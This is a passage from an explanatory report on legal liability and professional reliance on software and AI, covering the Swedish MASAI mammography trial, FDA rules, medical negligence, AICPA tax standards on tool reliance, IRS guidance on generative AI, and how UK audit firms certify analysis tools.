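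Few auditors are ready to do this work. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a letter in which business groups called the present system of AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked comprehensive standards. California's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to set the criteria and application requirements for auditors who want its recognition.

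Ohio's bill would have a larger effect. According to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission, its presumption would protect those who deploy a verified model as well as those who build it. A clinic might benefit even if it had used a sound model on the wrong patient, although the patient's family could contest the presumption with evidence like Salloum's. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* (2026) lists two committee hearings in March.

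Other states have moved more cautiously. Fathom (2026) announced in April that Virginia had ordered a study of independent verification. Connecticut's legislature approved a pilot with up to five verifiers. Companies that pass verification would gain what Fathom calls "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits.

### The European rule for defective software

The European Union has taken the opposite approach to the RISE Act. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

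An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts consider how the manufacturer presented it and how people could reasonably be expected to use it. On facts like those in *Sampson*, the brochure would therefore be evidence of what the program should have been able to do, as well as part of a fraud claim.

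The directive also eases the problem of proof that Mello and Guha found in American cases. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume the defect once the claimant shows that it is likely, though the manufacturer can rebut the presumption.

A manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit its liability to the injured person. It also cannot reduce its payment because someone else, such as a doctor, shares the fault, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the doctor afterwards. HeartWise's licence would have mattered much less under these rules.

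However, the directive mainly protects people from physical harm. Only individuals can claim, and not for purely financial loss or for damage to property they used exclusively for professional purposes. Neither Mortenson, which lost money on its bid, nor a company whose machine sagged on a short timber beam could use it to recover their losses. Those customers would still depend on their contracts with the vendor and on whatever they could recover from the professional who trusted the program. National negligence law still governs that professional's conduct, so a European doctor who acts on a defective report can be liable alongside the software's maker.

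## AI reading of mammograms

Roughly speaking, HeartWise's program compared heart measurements with a table, so an expert could have checked its ranges by reading the table. Nobody can do that with an AI model that reads mammograms, the X-ray images doctors use to look for breast cancer in women without symptoms. Its developers give a neural network many thousands of past scans, label the ones that contained cancer, and let a training procedure adjust the network's numbers until its answers fit the labels, instead of writing rules for what a tumour looks like.

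The model therefore has no specification, and a tester who ran every line of its code would learn little, as with the language model that writes aircraft software. But the question in reading a mammogram is narrow, and doctors can usually find out the answer. A biopsy confirms a cancer, a tumour appears in the next year or two, or no cancer appears. So researchers can validate the model without understanding it, by testing it on scans from the population it will be used for and counting its mistakes.

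### How the Swedish trial sorted scans

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Two readers find more cancers than one, but many countries are short of breast radiologists. A team led from Lund University in Sweden set up the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) to test whether software could pick out the scans that need a second reader. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the method and reports the first results.

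The trial used version 1.7.0 of Transpara, a program that the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical developed with more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. Transpara gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. After a radiographer took a woman's images, the hospital's image system randomly assigned her to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read the examination without AI, and the second could see the first's opinion, as is usual in that region. In the AI group, one radiologist read the examination if it scored 1 to 9, and two read it if it scored 10.

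Radiologists in the AI group saw the score of every scan. For scans that scored 8 or above, they could also see marks on suspicious areas after first looking at the images without the marks. A radiologist always decided whether to call the woman back for more tests.

Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the scores. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on scans scored as low-risk and to look harder at those scored as high-risk. MASAI therefore validated a procedure made up of the software, the readers and the sorting rule. It did not measure how Transpara would perform alone.

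### Cancers, false alarms and workload

The first analysis covered about 80,000 women. Its main purpose was to check safety, because a single reader might miss cancers that a second would have caught. The researchers could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women.

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 39,996 | 40,024 |
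| Cancers found | 244 (6.1 per 1,000) | 203 (5.1 per 1,000) |
| Women called back | 861 | 817 |
| Called back but had no cancer | 617 (1.5%) | 614 (1.5%) |
| Readings by radiologists | 46,345 | 83,231 |

The AI group needed 44 percent fewer readings. Lång and colleagues estimated that this would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work at 50 scans an hour. The difference in cancers found just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052). *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the trial's three analyses, reports that the difference was clearly significant once all 105,934 women had enrolled, with 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group.

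The scores concentrated the cancers in a small share of the scans.

| Score | Readers | Women | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The trial didn't test whether the scans in the first row need a human reader, since a radiologist read all of them. Among women with scores of 1 to 9, radiologists made about a quarter of the recalls because the woman had reported a symptom, such as a lump. A program that receives only the images doesn't have that information.

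### Cancers that appeared between screenings

Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screening appointments, and they show what screening missed. They tend to be more dangerous than the cancers screening finds. Before the trial began, the MASAI team chose the interval cancer rate as its main measure, and they followed the women for two years.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The team had decided in advance to accept the AI procedure if the results ruled out an increase of more than 20 percent, so the procedure narrowly passed. The data are consistent with anything from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase, and the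 figure of 12 percent fewer interval cancers is the point estimate within that range.

Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was higher in the AI group. Screening in that group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and another 1.55 per 1,000 appeared later, so sensitivity was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5 percent, compared with 73.8 percent in the control group. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared, was 98.5 percent in both groups.

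The sensitivity figure is hard to interpret because two randomly divided groups of this size should have had almost the same number of cancers, yet the total was 7.95 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.76 without it. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.21 fewer appeared between screenings, so most of the extra cancers would not have appeared before the next screening. Some would probably have been found at that screening, and finding them sooner may help. Others may have been overdiagnosed, meaning that they would never have harmed the woman and her treatment was unnecessary.

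There is evidence for both explanations. In the first analysis, 60 of the AI group's cancers were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, against 38 in the control group, and low-grade in situ cancers are the most likely to be harmless. But the AI group also had more invasive cancers, 184 against 165. An expert panel judged in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and took this as a sign of real benefit. Sánchez points out that none of the three analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* that later screening rounds with the same women would help show the long-term benefits and risks.

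### Other populations, scanners and versions

MASAI gives a woman good reason to trust the procedure if she, her scanner and her radiologist are similar to those in the trial, and less reason the more they differ.

The women came from four screening sites in south-west Sweden, and the researchers collected no data on race or ethnicity. All the images came from one model of GE Healthcare scanner. Sixteen radiologists at a single unit, 14 of whom had more than five years' experience, read the images, so a less experienced reader working alone might do worse.

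How mammograms are read without AI also matters. Radiologists in the United States usually read screening mammograms alone, so an American clinic would be adding software to one reader rather than replacing a second. In Germany, two radiologists read each scan independently, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The Swedish control group had a weaker check, because the second reader knew the first one's opinion. The European panel notes that nonrandomized studies elsewhere found 17 and 18 percent more cancers with AI. These results are encouraging, but such studies can't rule out other differences between the women or the radiologists.

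The share of scans that receive a given score may vary from place to place. Transpara's makers calibrated it to give a score of 10 to about 10 percent of scans, but in MASAI it gave that score to only 7 percent. A clinic that adopts the sorting rule would be wise to track the distribution of its own scores for a few months before it assigns any scans to a single reader.

ScreenPoint has since released newer versions. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared version 1.7 with version 2.1 on Norwegian screening data. The newer version gave 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, up from 87.1 percent. For interval cancers the figures were 44.5 and 45.0 percent, so the update made almost no difference for the cancers that radiologists had missed or could not yet see. Lång's team has kept the trial's mammograms so that researchers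 can run them through later software. This can show how the scores change, but not how radiologists would have reacted to the new scores.

### FDA authorisation and planned updates

In the United States, software that analyses a medical image is a medical device and needs FDA authorisation. There are three main routes. Under the 510(k) process, the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval, the most demanding route, is for the highest-risk devices.

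Transpara has 510(k) clearance. David Simon told Physicians Practice's *Tech at warp speed* (2026) that the 510(k) process doesn't usually require clinical data. Clearance alone doesn't mean that anyone has run a trial like MASAI on a product, so a radiologist who wants to know how it performs in practice has to look for separate evidence.

The evidence can be stronger for software whose answers no specialist will check. Sánchez describes a trial, in 900 people with diabetes, of a program that looks for eye disease by itself. It detected 87.2 percent of the cases and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of the people without the disease, which met targets the developers had set in advance for the FDA. Medicine has accepted this AI model for a single narrow question, although nobody checks its individual answers.

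Updates are a problem because an improved model is a different model. An aircraft company that installs a new version of a qualified tool has to reopen the qualification. The FDA lets a device maker do part of the equivalent work early through a "predetermined change control plan", explained in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and validate them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the plans are available under all three routes to authorisation and that some changes still require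 a new submission.

A mammography company that plans to retrain its model every year on more scans might commit to releasing each new version only if it finds at least as many cancers as the old one in a fixed set of test scans, with no more false alarms. The agency would review that test once, in advance. This arrangement is sensible, but the radiologist needs to keep track of which version she is using, because it may have the same name as the product in a published trial but contain a retrained model.

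### Decision-support software and the basis of a recommendation

Some medical software needs no FDA authorisation at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions:

- it does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a test or sensor;
- it works with medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines;
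- it gives recommendations to a health professional;
- it lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA revised its interpretation of these conditions in January 2026. Its current guidance is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes. A program that reads mammograms fails the first condition, so it is always a device. A program that uses a woman's family history, past mammogram results and genetic test to suggest that her doctor consider more frequent screening can meet all four conditions.

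To satisfy the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers state which patients the software is for and what inputs it requires. They should also explain in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, so that a doctor can tell whether the data represent her own patients. The output should flag missing or unexpected patient data. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, because the doctor has no time for review and people under time pressure are more likely to accept a machine's suggestion.

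The FDA had wanted exempt software to offer a range of options, but in its January revision it said it won't enforce its device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* lists this among the three main changes. The agency also added wording about automation and urgency to the condition on independent review, so software for urgent decisions is still more likely to count as a device, according to an analysis in the National Law Review.

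The FDA's rule resembles the aviation rule on verified output but is looser. EASA expects a full and independent check, while the FDA requires only that the doctor be able to review the basis for a recommendation. A plain account of how a model was trained helps her decide whether it suits her patients, but is much less help in deciding whether a particular recommendation is right. If she stops reviewing, she is relying on software that the FDA never had to authorise.

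### Following a wrong reading

If Transpara gives a scan a score of 3, the only radiologist to read it sees nothing, and the woman finds a tumour eleven months later, has the radiologist breached her duty of care?

Berz (2026), a legal scholar at Oxford, considers a similar case in English law in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*. A doctor orders no further tests after a program fails to flag a brain tumour. Berz argues that the doctor starts in a good position if a respected body has recommended the program, such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England. Her position weakens if she used the program outside its intended scope, if nobody had validated it for patients like hers, or if other evidence pointed the other way. When a mistake could be grave and the program doesn't give an understandable reason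 for its answer, she may have to investigate further.

The radiologist in the Swedish example would have a strong defence under that approach if she worked in a programme like MASAI, because she read the scan herself and single reading of low-scoring scans was part of a procedure that had passed a large trial. Her defence would be weaker if the woman had mentioned a lump. She could be in trouble if she had relied on the score without looking at the images, because the trial tested scores together with a radiologist's reading. The trial doesn't show how often radiologists accept a wrong score, though other experiments have measured this, and Lång and colleagues warn that good results could encourage people to rely on the software too much over time.

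American jurors may be lenient towards doctors who follow AI. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, described a study to Physicians Practice in which potential jurors tended to see following an AI recommendation as reasonable even when the recommendation departed from the standard of care.

### Overriding a right one

Suppose the software flags a scan, the radiologist judges the mark harmless, and the woman turns out to have cancer. In hindsight, the case against the radiologist looks very strong, because the software had marked the place to look.

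In a 2025 randomised experiment, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues presented mock jurors with a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. According to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026), the jurors were more likely to hold the radiologist liable when an AI program had flagged the abnormality. Bernstein told AJMC that they also judged this radiologist more harshly than one who had made the same mistake without AI. He suggested that the public may think AI is more accurate than it is.

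Participants were less likely to side with the patient when the researchers gave them the program's error rates. The relevant rate is the false discovery rate (the share of flags that are wrong) when a radiologist dismissed a flag, and the false omission rate (the share of all-clears that miss disease) when she missed disease that the AI also missed. AJMC also describes a later study in which jurors judged that the radiologist had met the standard of care when she had read the scan once without AI and again with it.

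These experiments measure how laypeople react to a short written case, not how a jury decides after days of expert testimony. They also matter less in England, where a judge normally decides negligence claims without a jury. Still, most claims settle, and lawyers base settlements on what they expect a jury to do.

MASAI shows why error rates could change a juror's mind. Of the 2,875 women to whom Transpara gave a score of 10, 208 (about 7 percent) had a cancer that screening confirmed. Radiologists routinely disagreed with the software. They recalled 416 of these women and cleared the other 2,459. They also cleared 301 of the 490 scans that Transpara ranked in the top 1 percent, although their instructions were to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

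A few of those decisions were probably wrong. In earlier studies of the same version, 45 percent of interval cancers had scored 10 at the previous screening. A woman whose cancer appeared after a score of 10 could cite that score in court, and the radiologist would need a better defence than that high scores are generally unreliable. Berz advises doctors to record the software's output and their reasons for accepting or rejecting it. English courts can draw conclusions against a defendant who should have kept a record and didn't.

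### Could deference become a duty?

*When AIs Outperform Doctors*, a 2019 paper by Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau, argues that once a machine is demonstrably better than human diagnosticians, "malpractice law will require the use of the superior technology" in some kinds of diagnosis. Competent doctors adopt tools that find more disease, so a doctor who doesn't use them falls below the ordinary standard of care, much as the owner of the tugs did by not having working radios. If doctors who overrule the machine are wrong more often than it is, each overruling becomes hard to defend, and the safest course for a doctor is to agree with the machine.

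They regarded this as a danger because doctors who always agreed with the machine would lose the ability to check it, and later models would learn from new cases that increasingly contained the machine's own diagnoses. They proposed changing the law to keep doctors meaningfully involved.

Berz replies that existing law doesn't lead there, because reasonable care is not the same as better average performance. A model that outperforms the average radiologist may not outperform a particular radiologist. It may also do worse for patients underrepresented in its training data, so requiring everyone to follow it could improve results overall while harming a minority. And a doctor can act reasonably only on what she can assess. If she can't estimate the risk of an error for the patient in front of her, Berz writes, "the law cannot mandate what cannot be meaningfully evaluated".

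She does accept that a duty could arise, but only if regulators have approved the tool, a body such as NICE has endorsed it, and the developers have disclosed its scope, data and limits. A doctor who then declined to use it would have to give a reason beyond unease. The law could expect a doctor to follow a particular output only if the doctor could also understand in clinical terms why the tool had produced it. Simon told Physicians Practice that the turning point in American law will depend on how widespread a tool is, and that the change will come gradually, specialty by specialty.

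Taken alone, Berz's point about averages would also count against prescribing drugs. Doctors prescribe them based on average trial results, usually without knowing whether a particular patient will benefit, and this is widely accepted as reasonable. Berz says that drug approval gives doctors an assurance that the approval of AI devices doesn't. That was a fair complaint about most products, but a randomised trial in the population a tool will serve provides much of that assurance. Her demand that a doctor understand each output is also debatable, since she concedes that the tools for explaining a model's output can overwhelm their users.

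Her conclusion about deference is still right for mammograms. Radiologists made the final decision in both of MASAI's groups, so the results support using the software but give no evidence for obeying it. A radiologist who had deferred to every score of 10 would have recalled 2,875 women to find cancer in a few more than 208. If the evidence creates a duty, it falls first on the people who run screening programmes, who decide whether to buy the software and how many readers each scan gets. A radiologist can't install it alone, and Berz notes that the English health service lists 29 compliance steps for adopting such a tool, 20 of them legally necessary.

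## Tax preparation software

American accountants who do tax work have a written rule on relying on software, whereas Froomkin and Berz had to work out from general negligence law when a doctor may rely on a program. Since January 2024, the tax standards of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the national body for certified public accountants, have included a section on "reliance on tools". The standards are enforceable against AICPA members, according to AICPA's *Statements on Standards for Tax Services No. 1–4* (2026).

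Under section 1.4, a member "may reasonably rely on tools" when she provides tax services. She should use appropriate professional judgement and care, and all her other professional obligations still apply. The AICPA defines a tool as any resource used in the work, and its examples include preparation software, calculation aids, statistical models and artificial intelligence. It adds in its explanations that a member should take "reasonable steps" to determine that a tool suits the intended purpose, and that a tool should improve her understanding of an issue without replacing her judgement.

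The AICPA's tax standards, including this rule, can apply to licensed accountants who never joined the AICPA, because many licensing jurisdictions have adopted its code of conduct. Journal of Accountancy's *How tax practice standards affect CPAs* reports that, of 55 American jurisdictions, nine have adopted the code in full and 28 with exceptions.

An aircraft company must either qualify a tool or verify everything it produces. The AICPA asks an accountant only to make a reasonable enquiry into the tool and a reasonable review of its results, and she need not recalculate the return. *Technology and tax standards*, a guide to the section published in the AICPA's magazine *The Tax Adviser*, gives the practical reason that a member who had to verify every output might get no real benefit from the tool.

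### A law that changes in March

The tax agency's forms and instructions specify much of what a return-preparation program does, because they set which amounts go on which lines and how to combine them. A program that follows them can still become wrong if the law changes after the vendor has written it. In March 2021, for example, Congress exempted from tax up to $10,200 of the unemployment benefits that many people had received in 2020, after some of them had already filed their returns.

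Suppose Congress passes a similar law next March, and a three-person accounting firm is still using the program it installed in January, which counts unemployment benefits as taxable income. A client who earned $30,000 last year and received $10,000 in unemployment benefits is in the 12 percent bracket, so he would pay $1,200 too much.

The Tax Adviser's *SSTS 1.4* proposes questions for firms too small to test their software in depth. It starts with the source of the tool, and recommends subscription software from well-known companies because they earn their money by keeping it current. The firm's program easily meets this standard, but that is only indirect evidence of accuracy, since NASTRAN was also well known.

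The next question concerns updates. The firm should install each one on release and regularly check for any it missed. But the column warns that some updates, such as those for retroactive law changes, will not arrive in time. The accountant therefore still needs to follow the tax news herself. The remaining questions won't help her much if she doesn't know about a new law.

If she does know, she can see that the program still works for this client's wages but won't work for his unemployment benefit until the vendor updates it. She can wait for the update if the filing deadline allows. She can also override the program and enter the exempt amount by hand, but tax programs pass data to one another, and according to the column, a program for estimating future payments may import the client's income without the override.

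She must then check the result against the new law. With the benefit exempt, the client's taxable income should be $10,000 lower than the January version shows and his tax $1,200 lower, which she can confirm in a minute. If she uses instructions she downloaded in January, she will get the program's answer again, just as the engineer would have by checking the short beam with the same bending formula.

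Lastly, the firm needs a control for failures that is proportionate to the harm they could do. Here, the firm could list every client who received unemployment benefits and whose return it filed before the law passed, so that someone follows up with each of them.

### Asking a chatbot instead

An accountant might ask a general chatbot whether a benefit is taxable. The Tax Adviser's guide considers a similar case, in which an accountant asks a chatbot a client's question about business income tax. It concludes that relying on the answer without review would not be reasonable, because the accountant would be replacing her judgement with the chatbot's.

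The small-firm questions help explain why. She may pay for a chatbot subscription, but it doesn't include tax updates, so the reason for preferring subscription software mostly doesn't apply. She also can't look up which law changes the model reflects. Tax experts warned in a CBS News report that chatbots might miss the changes in the big tax act of 2025. A chatbot that searches the web might find the March law, but it might also find an opinion piece or an earlier draft of the bill with a different limit.

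How well a chatbot suits tax preparation depends heavily on the task. The Star's *A word to the wise* (March 2026) describes tests in which chatbots did well on simple tax questions and on explaining a complex form in familiar language. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, calculated one fictional refund correctly after fetching a form it lacked, but made many errors in other tests. Landymore reports in *Tax-Bot Cometh* that four chatbots tested by the New York Times missed the tax owed by more than $2,000 on average. Newer models have since come out, so an accountant cannot assume that these results, good or bad, apply to the one she uses now.

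The column for small firms generally favors tools that can return "results not found" or "unknown". A generative model composes text from patterns in its data, and it may produce an answer even when it lacks the relevant law. If a research tool correctly answers 90 of an accountant's 100 questions and returns nothing for the other ten, she researches those ten herself. If it instead gives ten wrong answers that look just like the right ones, she has to check all 100 to find them.

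The advantage is smaller in practice than in that example. A search of a tax library can return nothing because the accountant typed the wrong term, or it can return a real ruling that does not apply. Chatbots can also answer that they don't know. The important measure is how often a tool gives no answer when it should give none, and an accountant cannot learn that just from knowing that the tool can do so.

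The guide advises the accountant to review the chatbot's answer as she would a colleague's work, by checking the reasoning, opening the sources, and confirming that the law fits the client's facts. If the chatbot gives no sources, she should ask for them or find her own authority. She may also use it as a second reviewer of a conclusion she has already reached, provided it isn't simply agreeing with her. By contrast, the guide says a spreadsheet's standard functions need no detailed review. So although the AICPA puts AI and calculation aids in one list, an accountant who follows its magazine's advice does not rely on a chatbot the way she relies on a spreadsheet.

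Planning software with an AI component falls somewhere between the two. In a sample case in The Tax Adviser's *Tax ethical standards in data protection and reliance on tools*, an accountant uploads a client's last return and the software recommends ways to save tax. She runs some test computations and notes that other accountants review the product favourably, and the column concludes that she has met the standard. Her computations are a sensible way to check the arithmetic but a poor way to check the recommendations, which could overlook something about the client even if the sums are correct. None of the three articles suggests asking the vendor for its own test results, which would be the obvious first step for an aircraft company or a device maker.

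### Taxpayers who blamed their software

Most American court decisions about faulty tax returns and software concern people who prepared their own returns. If taxpayers substantially understate their tax or are negligent, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can add a penalty of 20 percent of the underpayment. They can avoid it by showing reasonable cause and good faith, and the most important factor is how hard they tried to get the tax right.

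The US Tax Court remarked in *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000) that tax preparation software is "only as good as the information one inputs into ...", and judges have repeated that line ever since.

| Case | Taxpayer's explanation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *Bunney* (2000) | The software caused the errors | Upheld |
| *Lam* (2010) | She made the same mistakes in TurboTax two years running | Upheld |
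| *Parker* (2010) | TurboTax gave him wrong information about social security tax | Upheld |
| *Anyika* (2011) | The software miscalculated | Upheld |
| *Olsen* (2011) | He mistyped one entry | Excused |
| *Bulakites* (2017) | TurboTax was to blame | Upheld |

Lam and Parker both compared themselves to Timothy Geithner, the Treasury secretary, but the comparison helped neither of them. *You're Only as Good as Your Tax Software* (Marr, 2013) reports that Geithner had implied TurboTax was behind his failure to pay about $42,000 in self-employment taxes, and that the IRS had waived his penalties. In *Lam*, the U.S. Tax Court accepted that the errors were honest but found no flaw in the program, and noted that the couple had not consulted a professional or the IRS website.

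In *Busch*, the couple said the program contributed to the error. It would not accept cents, so a mortgage interest payment of $21,201.25 became a deduction of $2,120,125, as the blog Procedurally Taxing explains. They lost because they had not reviewed the return, according to Tax Notes' *Failure to Review Return Undermines Couple’s Penalty Defense*. The U.S. Tax Court's *Jacobson v. Comm'r* states the general principle that relying on software or a paid preparer is unreasonable if even a cursory review would reveal wrong entries.

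In *Olsen v. Comm'r* (2011), the U.S. Tax Court cancelled a $1,859 penalty against Kurt Olsen, a patent attorney who had prepared his return with tax software. His wife had received interest from a trust, along with a tax form that neither of them had seen before. Olsen upgraded his software to handle the form and entered the trust's name and number correctly, but he made a mistake that left the interest off the return. He reviewed the return and ran the program's verification features, which did not catch the mistake. The judge called it an isolated transcription error.

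Marr objects that the decision went against precedent and that the mistake was Olsen's, not the software's. Marr is right about the mistake, but that doesn't undermine the result, because the judge excused Olsen for his effort and never blamed the program. The decision also had some earlier support in *Thompson* (2007), cited in the *Lam* opinion, where the court found that a taxpayer behaved reasonably in obtaining software to help with his return. *Olsen* is not precedent, however, so other taxpayers cannot rely on it.

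These principles have rarely been tested on a program that was itself wrong. The law firm Mitchell Williams thinks the user is responsible unless there is evidence of a programming flaw or a mistaken instruction. The Anyikas offered no such evidence.

These cases don't establish what an accountant owes a client. A judge deciding on a penalty considers the taxpayer's experience and education, and an accountant can't expect the leniency an inexperienced taxpayer might get. Taxpayers also have a better defense if they hire an accountant, because relying on a professional's advice can count as reasonable cause if they gave complete information, whereas the court has seldom accepted reliance on a program. The accountant may then be liable to the client for a mistake made by the accountant's own software.

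### What the IRS expects of people who use AI

In June 2026 the IRS's Office of Professional Responsibility published guidelines on generative AI. The office can discipline accountants, lawyers and others who breach Circular 230, the Treasury's rules for practice before the IRS. *IRS Sets Introductory Guidelines on AI Use for Tax Professionals* (Bramwell, 2026) reprints the text. The guidelines interpret existing rules and create no new ones. Under them, due diligence requires practitioners to verify the facts, citations and calculations that AI produces, and competence requires them to understand how it generates content and where it can go wrong. On written advice, the office warns that "reliance may be unreasonable" if a system's logic is opaque.

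Read strictly, that warning would rule out relying on any large language model, and quite possibly on ordinary tax software, whose code accountants also cannot see. The difference is that an accountant can check the tax program's output line by line against the forms and instructions. The more workable reading is that she may use an opaque system if she can confirm its answer from sources she understands. AICPA (2026) likewise told members that the office was requiring human oversight and accountability, not forbidding AI.

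A commentator in Accounting Today would extend the Circular 230 rule on relying on other people to AI, saying the test "translates cleanly." Under that rule, the IRS presumes that a practitioner was diligent if she took reasonable care in engaging, supervising, training and evaluating the person whose work she used. Engaging and evaluating carry over well, but training does not, because a chatbot may repeat an error in its next conversation even after an accountant corrects it, while a junior colleague can be expected to learn from the correction.

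In *Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?* (2024, updated January 2026), the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, advises taxpayers not to rely solely on AI and reminds them that they remain responsible for their returns. It cites an informal Washington Post review in which two tax companies' chatbots gave inaccurate or irrelevant answers to as many as half of 16 complex questions. The law firm Wood LLP reports that the service doubts whether AI advice would count as reasonable cause if no tax professional had vetted it. The Tax Court's opinion in *Clinco* (2026) concerns legal authorities that AI had invented for a brief, so the older software cases remain the closest guide to how a court would treat a wrong figure on a return.

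The IRS also restricts its own use of generative AI, and has told employees not to use it for binding determinations, according to TaxProf Blog's *IRS Adopts Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). Cohn's *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* (2026) reports that incorrect answers from the agency's chat services could lead people to file incorrect returns.

### Section 1.4 in a malpractice suit

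Suppose the firm missed the March law and filed a return that listed the benefit as taxable. The client discovers the error four years later, after the usual three-year period for claiming a refund has passed, and sues for his $1,200.

Both sides would cite section 1.4. Stromsem (2024) notes in *How to Comply with the New SSTSs* that claimants often use the AICPA's tax standards to show that an accountant fell short, but that the standards may also help her defend her work. Most of the wording is flexible, using "should" rather than "must". Her lawyer could argue that the profession expressly allows reliance on established software and does not expect anyone to recalculate a return. The client's lawyer could answer that she had to take reasonable steps to check that the tool suited its purpose, and that a column in her professional magazine had warned about retroactive changes.

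The client has the better argument because the permission to rely on software covers how a program works, and the accountant's failure was not knowing the law. The accountant's position would be far stronger if the error had come from an obscure bug in the vendor's depreciation calculation that a reasonably careful review would not have caught.

In either case the court would treat the standard as evidence, like any professional custom, and not as a complete defence. Section 1.4 may also set a lower standard than the best accountants follow. Stromsem doubts that the AICPA would hold its members to a stricter standard than outside regulators do, because that would handicap them against non-CPA competitors.

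Records would matter more than the wording. According to Stromsem, an accountant need not have been right in hindsight but must be ready to show a reasonable effort. A dated log of updates and a note of the figures the accountant checked would show this with little work. He also suggests that staff disclose when an AI tool was a major source for their research, which would let the firm see what it needs to review.

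Section 1.4 would be little help to an accountant who copied a chatbot's answer into the return. In a negligence case, her opponent could cite the IRS guidelines and the AICPA magazine's conclusion that relying on a chatbot without reviewing its answer is unreasonable. Neither binds the court, but she would have trouble finding an expert to testify that competent accountants use chatbot answers without checking them.

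## Automated tools in audits

The three-person tax firm had to work out for itself whether its program was up to date, but an auditor at a large firm seldom makes that kind of decision alone. Auditors examine a company's financial statements and give an opinion on whether they contain material misstatements, meaning errors large enough to mislead the people who rely on them. Auditors now do much of this work with software that can read a whole ledger at once. At the big firms, a central team decides which software auditors may use and for what.

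Six American audit firms that belong to global networks used about 13 data-analysis tools each in 2018 and about 18 in 2023, according to *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024). The report is from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American public companies. An audit team would rarely have time to test 18 programs before starting work. In the UK, the quality standard ISQM (UK) 1 makes the firm responsible for obtaining and maintaining suitable technology.

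### How the largest British firms approve a tool

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, asked BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC how they approve tools, a process the FRC calls certification. It published the results in its *Thematic Review* (2025). The firms answered in the spring of 2024, so some practices have probably changed since.

Anyone in a firm's audit practice can usually propose a tool. The firm then requires a business case, and most firms would rather take a tool from their global network or build one than buy it from a vendor. If many audit teams will use the tool, a central team tests it. The testers may compare its output with what they expected from the same data, or read through its logic or code. The people who write the firm's audit methods also take part, because a program can calculate correctly and still be a poor way to gather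 evidence. Many firms then try the tool on a few audits, and some begin with lower-risk ones.

Firms approve tools for particular uses. At most firms, the certification process records what data the tool needs and whether it helps auditors assess risk, gather evidence or both. Only two of the six firms also recorded the tool's limitations on the certification form. The others told the FRC that they put this information in training or guidance, so an auditor who skips that material may know what the tool is approved for but not its limitations.

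The audit team still has to judge whether its audit falls within the approved use and check that the data it loads are complete and accurate. It also has to test any tool it writes for a single audit, such as a short Python program that matches invoices to deliveries. Most firms have a form on which the team explains why such a program is reliable, but the FRC found that the wording of some forms implied that filling them in was optional.

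Most firms recertified a tool only when it changed, and they generally relied on the tool's owner to notice when a change required recertification. One firm set a maximum of three years between certifications, and two made owners confirm every year that nothing important had changed. Some older tools had never been formally certified. The firms admitted that their processes might not address the particular risks of AI, and the FRC urged them to fix this as soon as possible.

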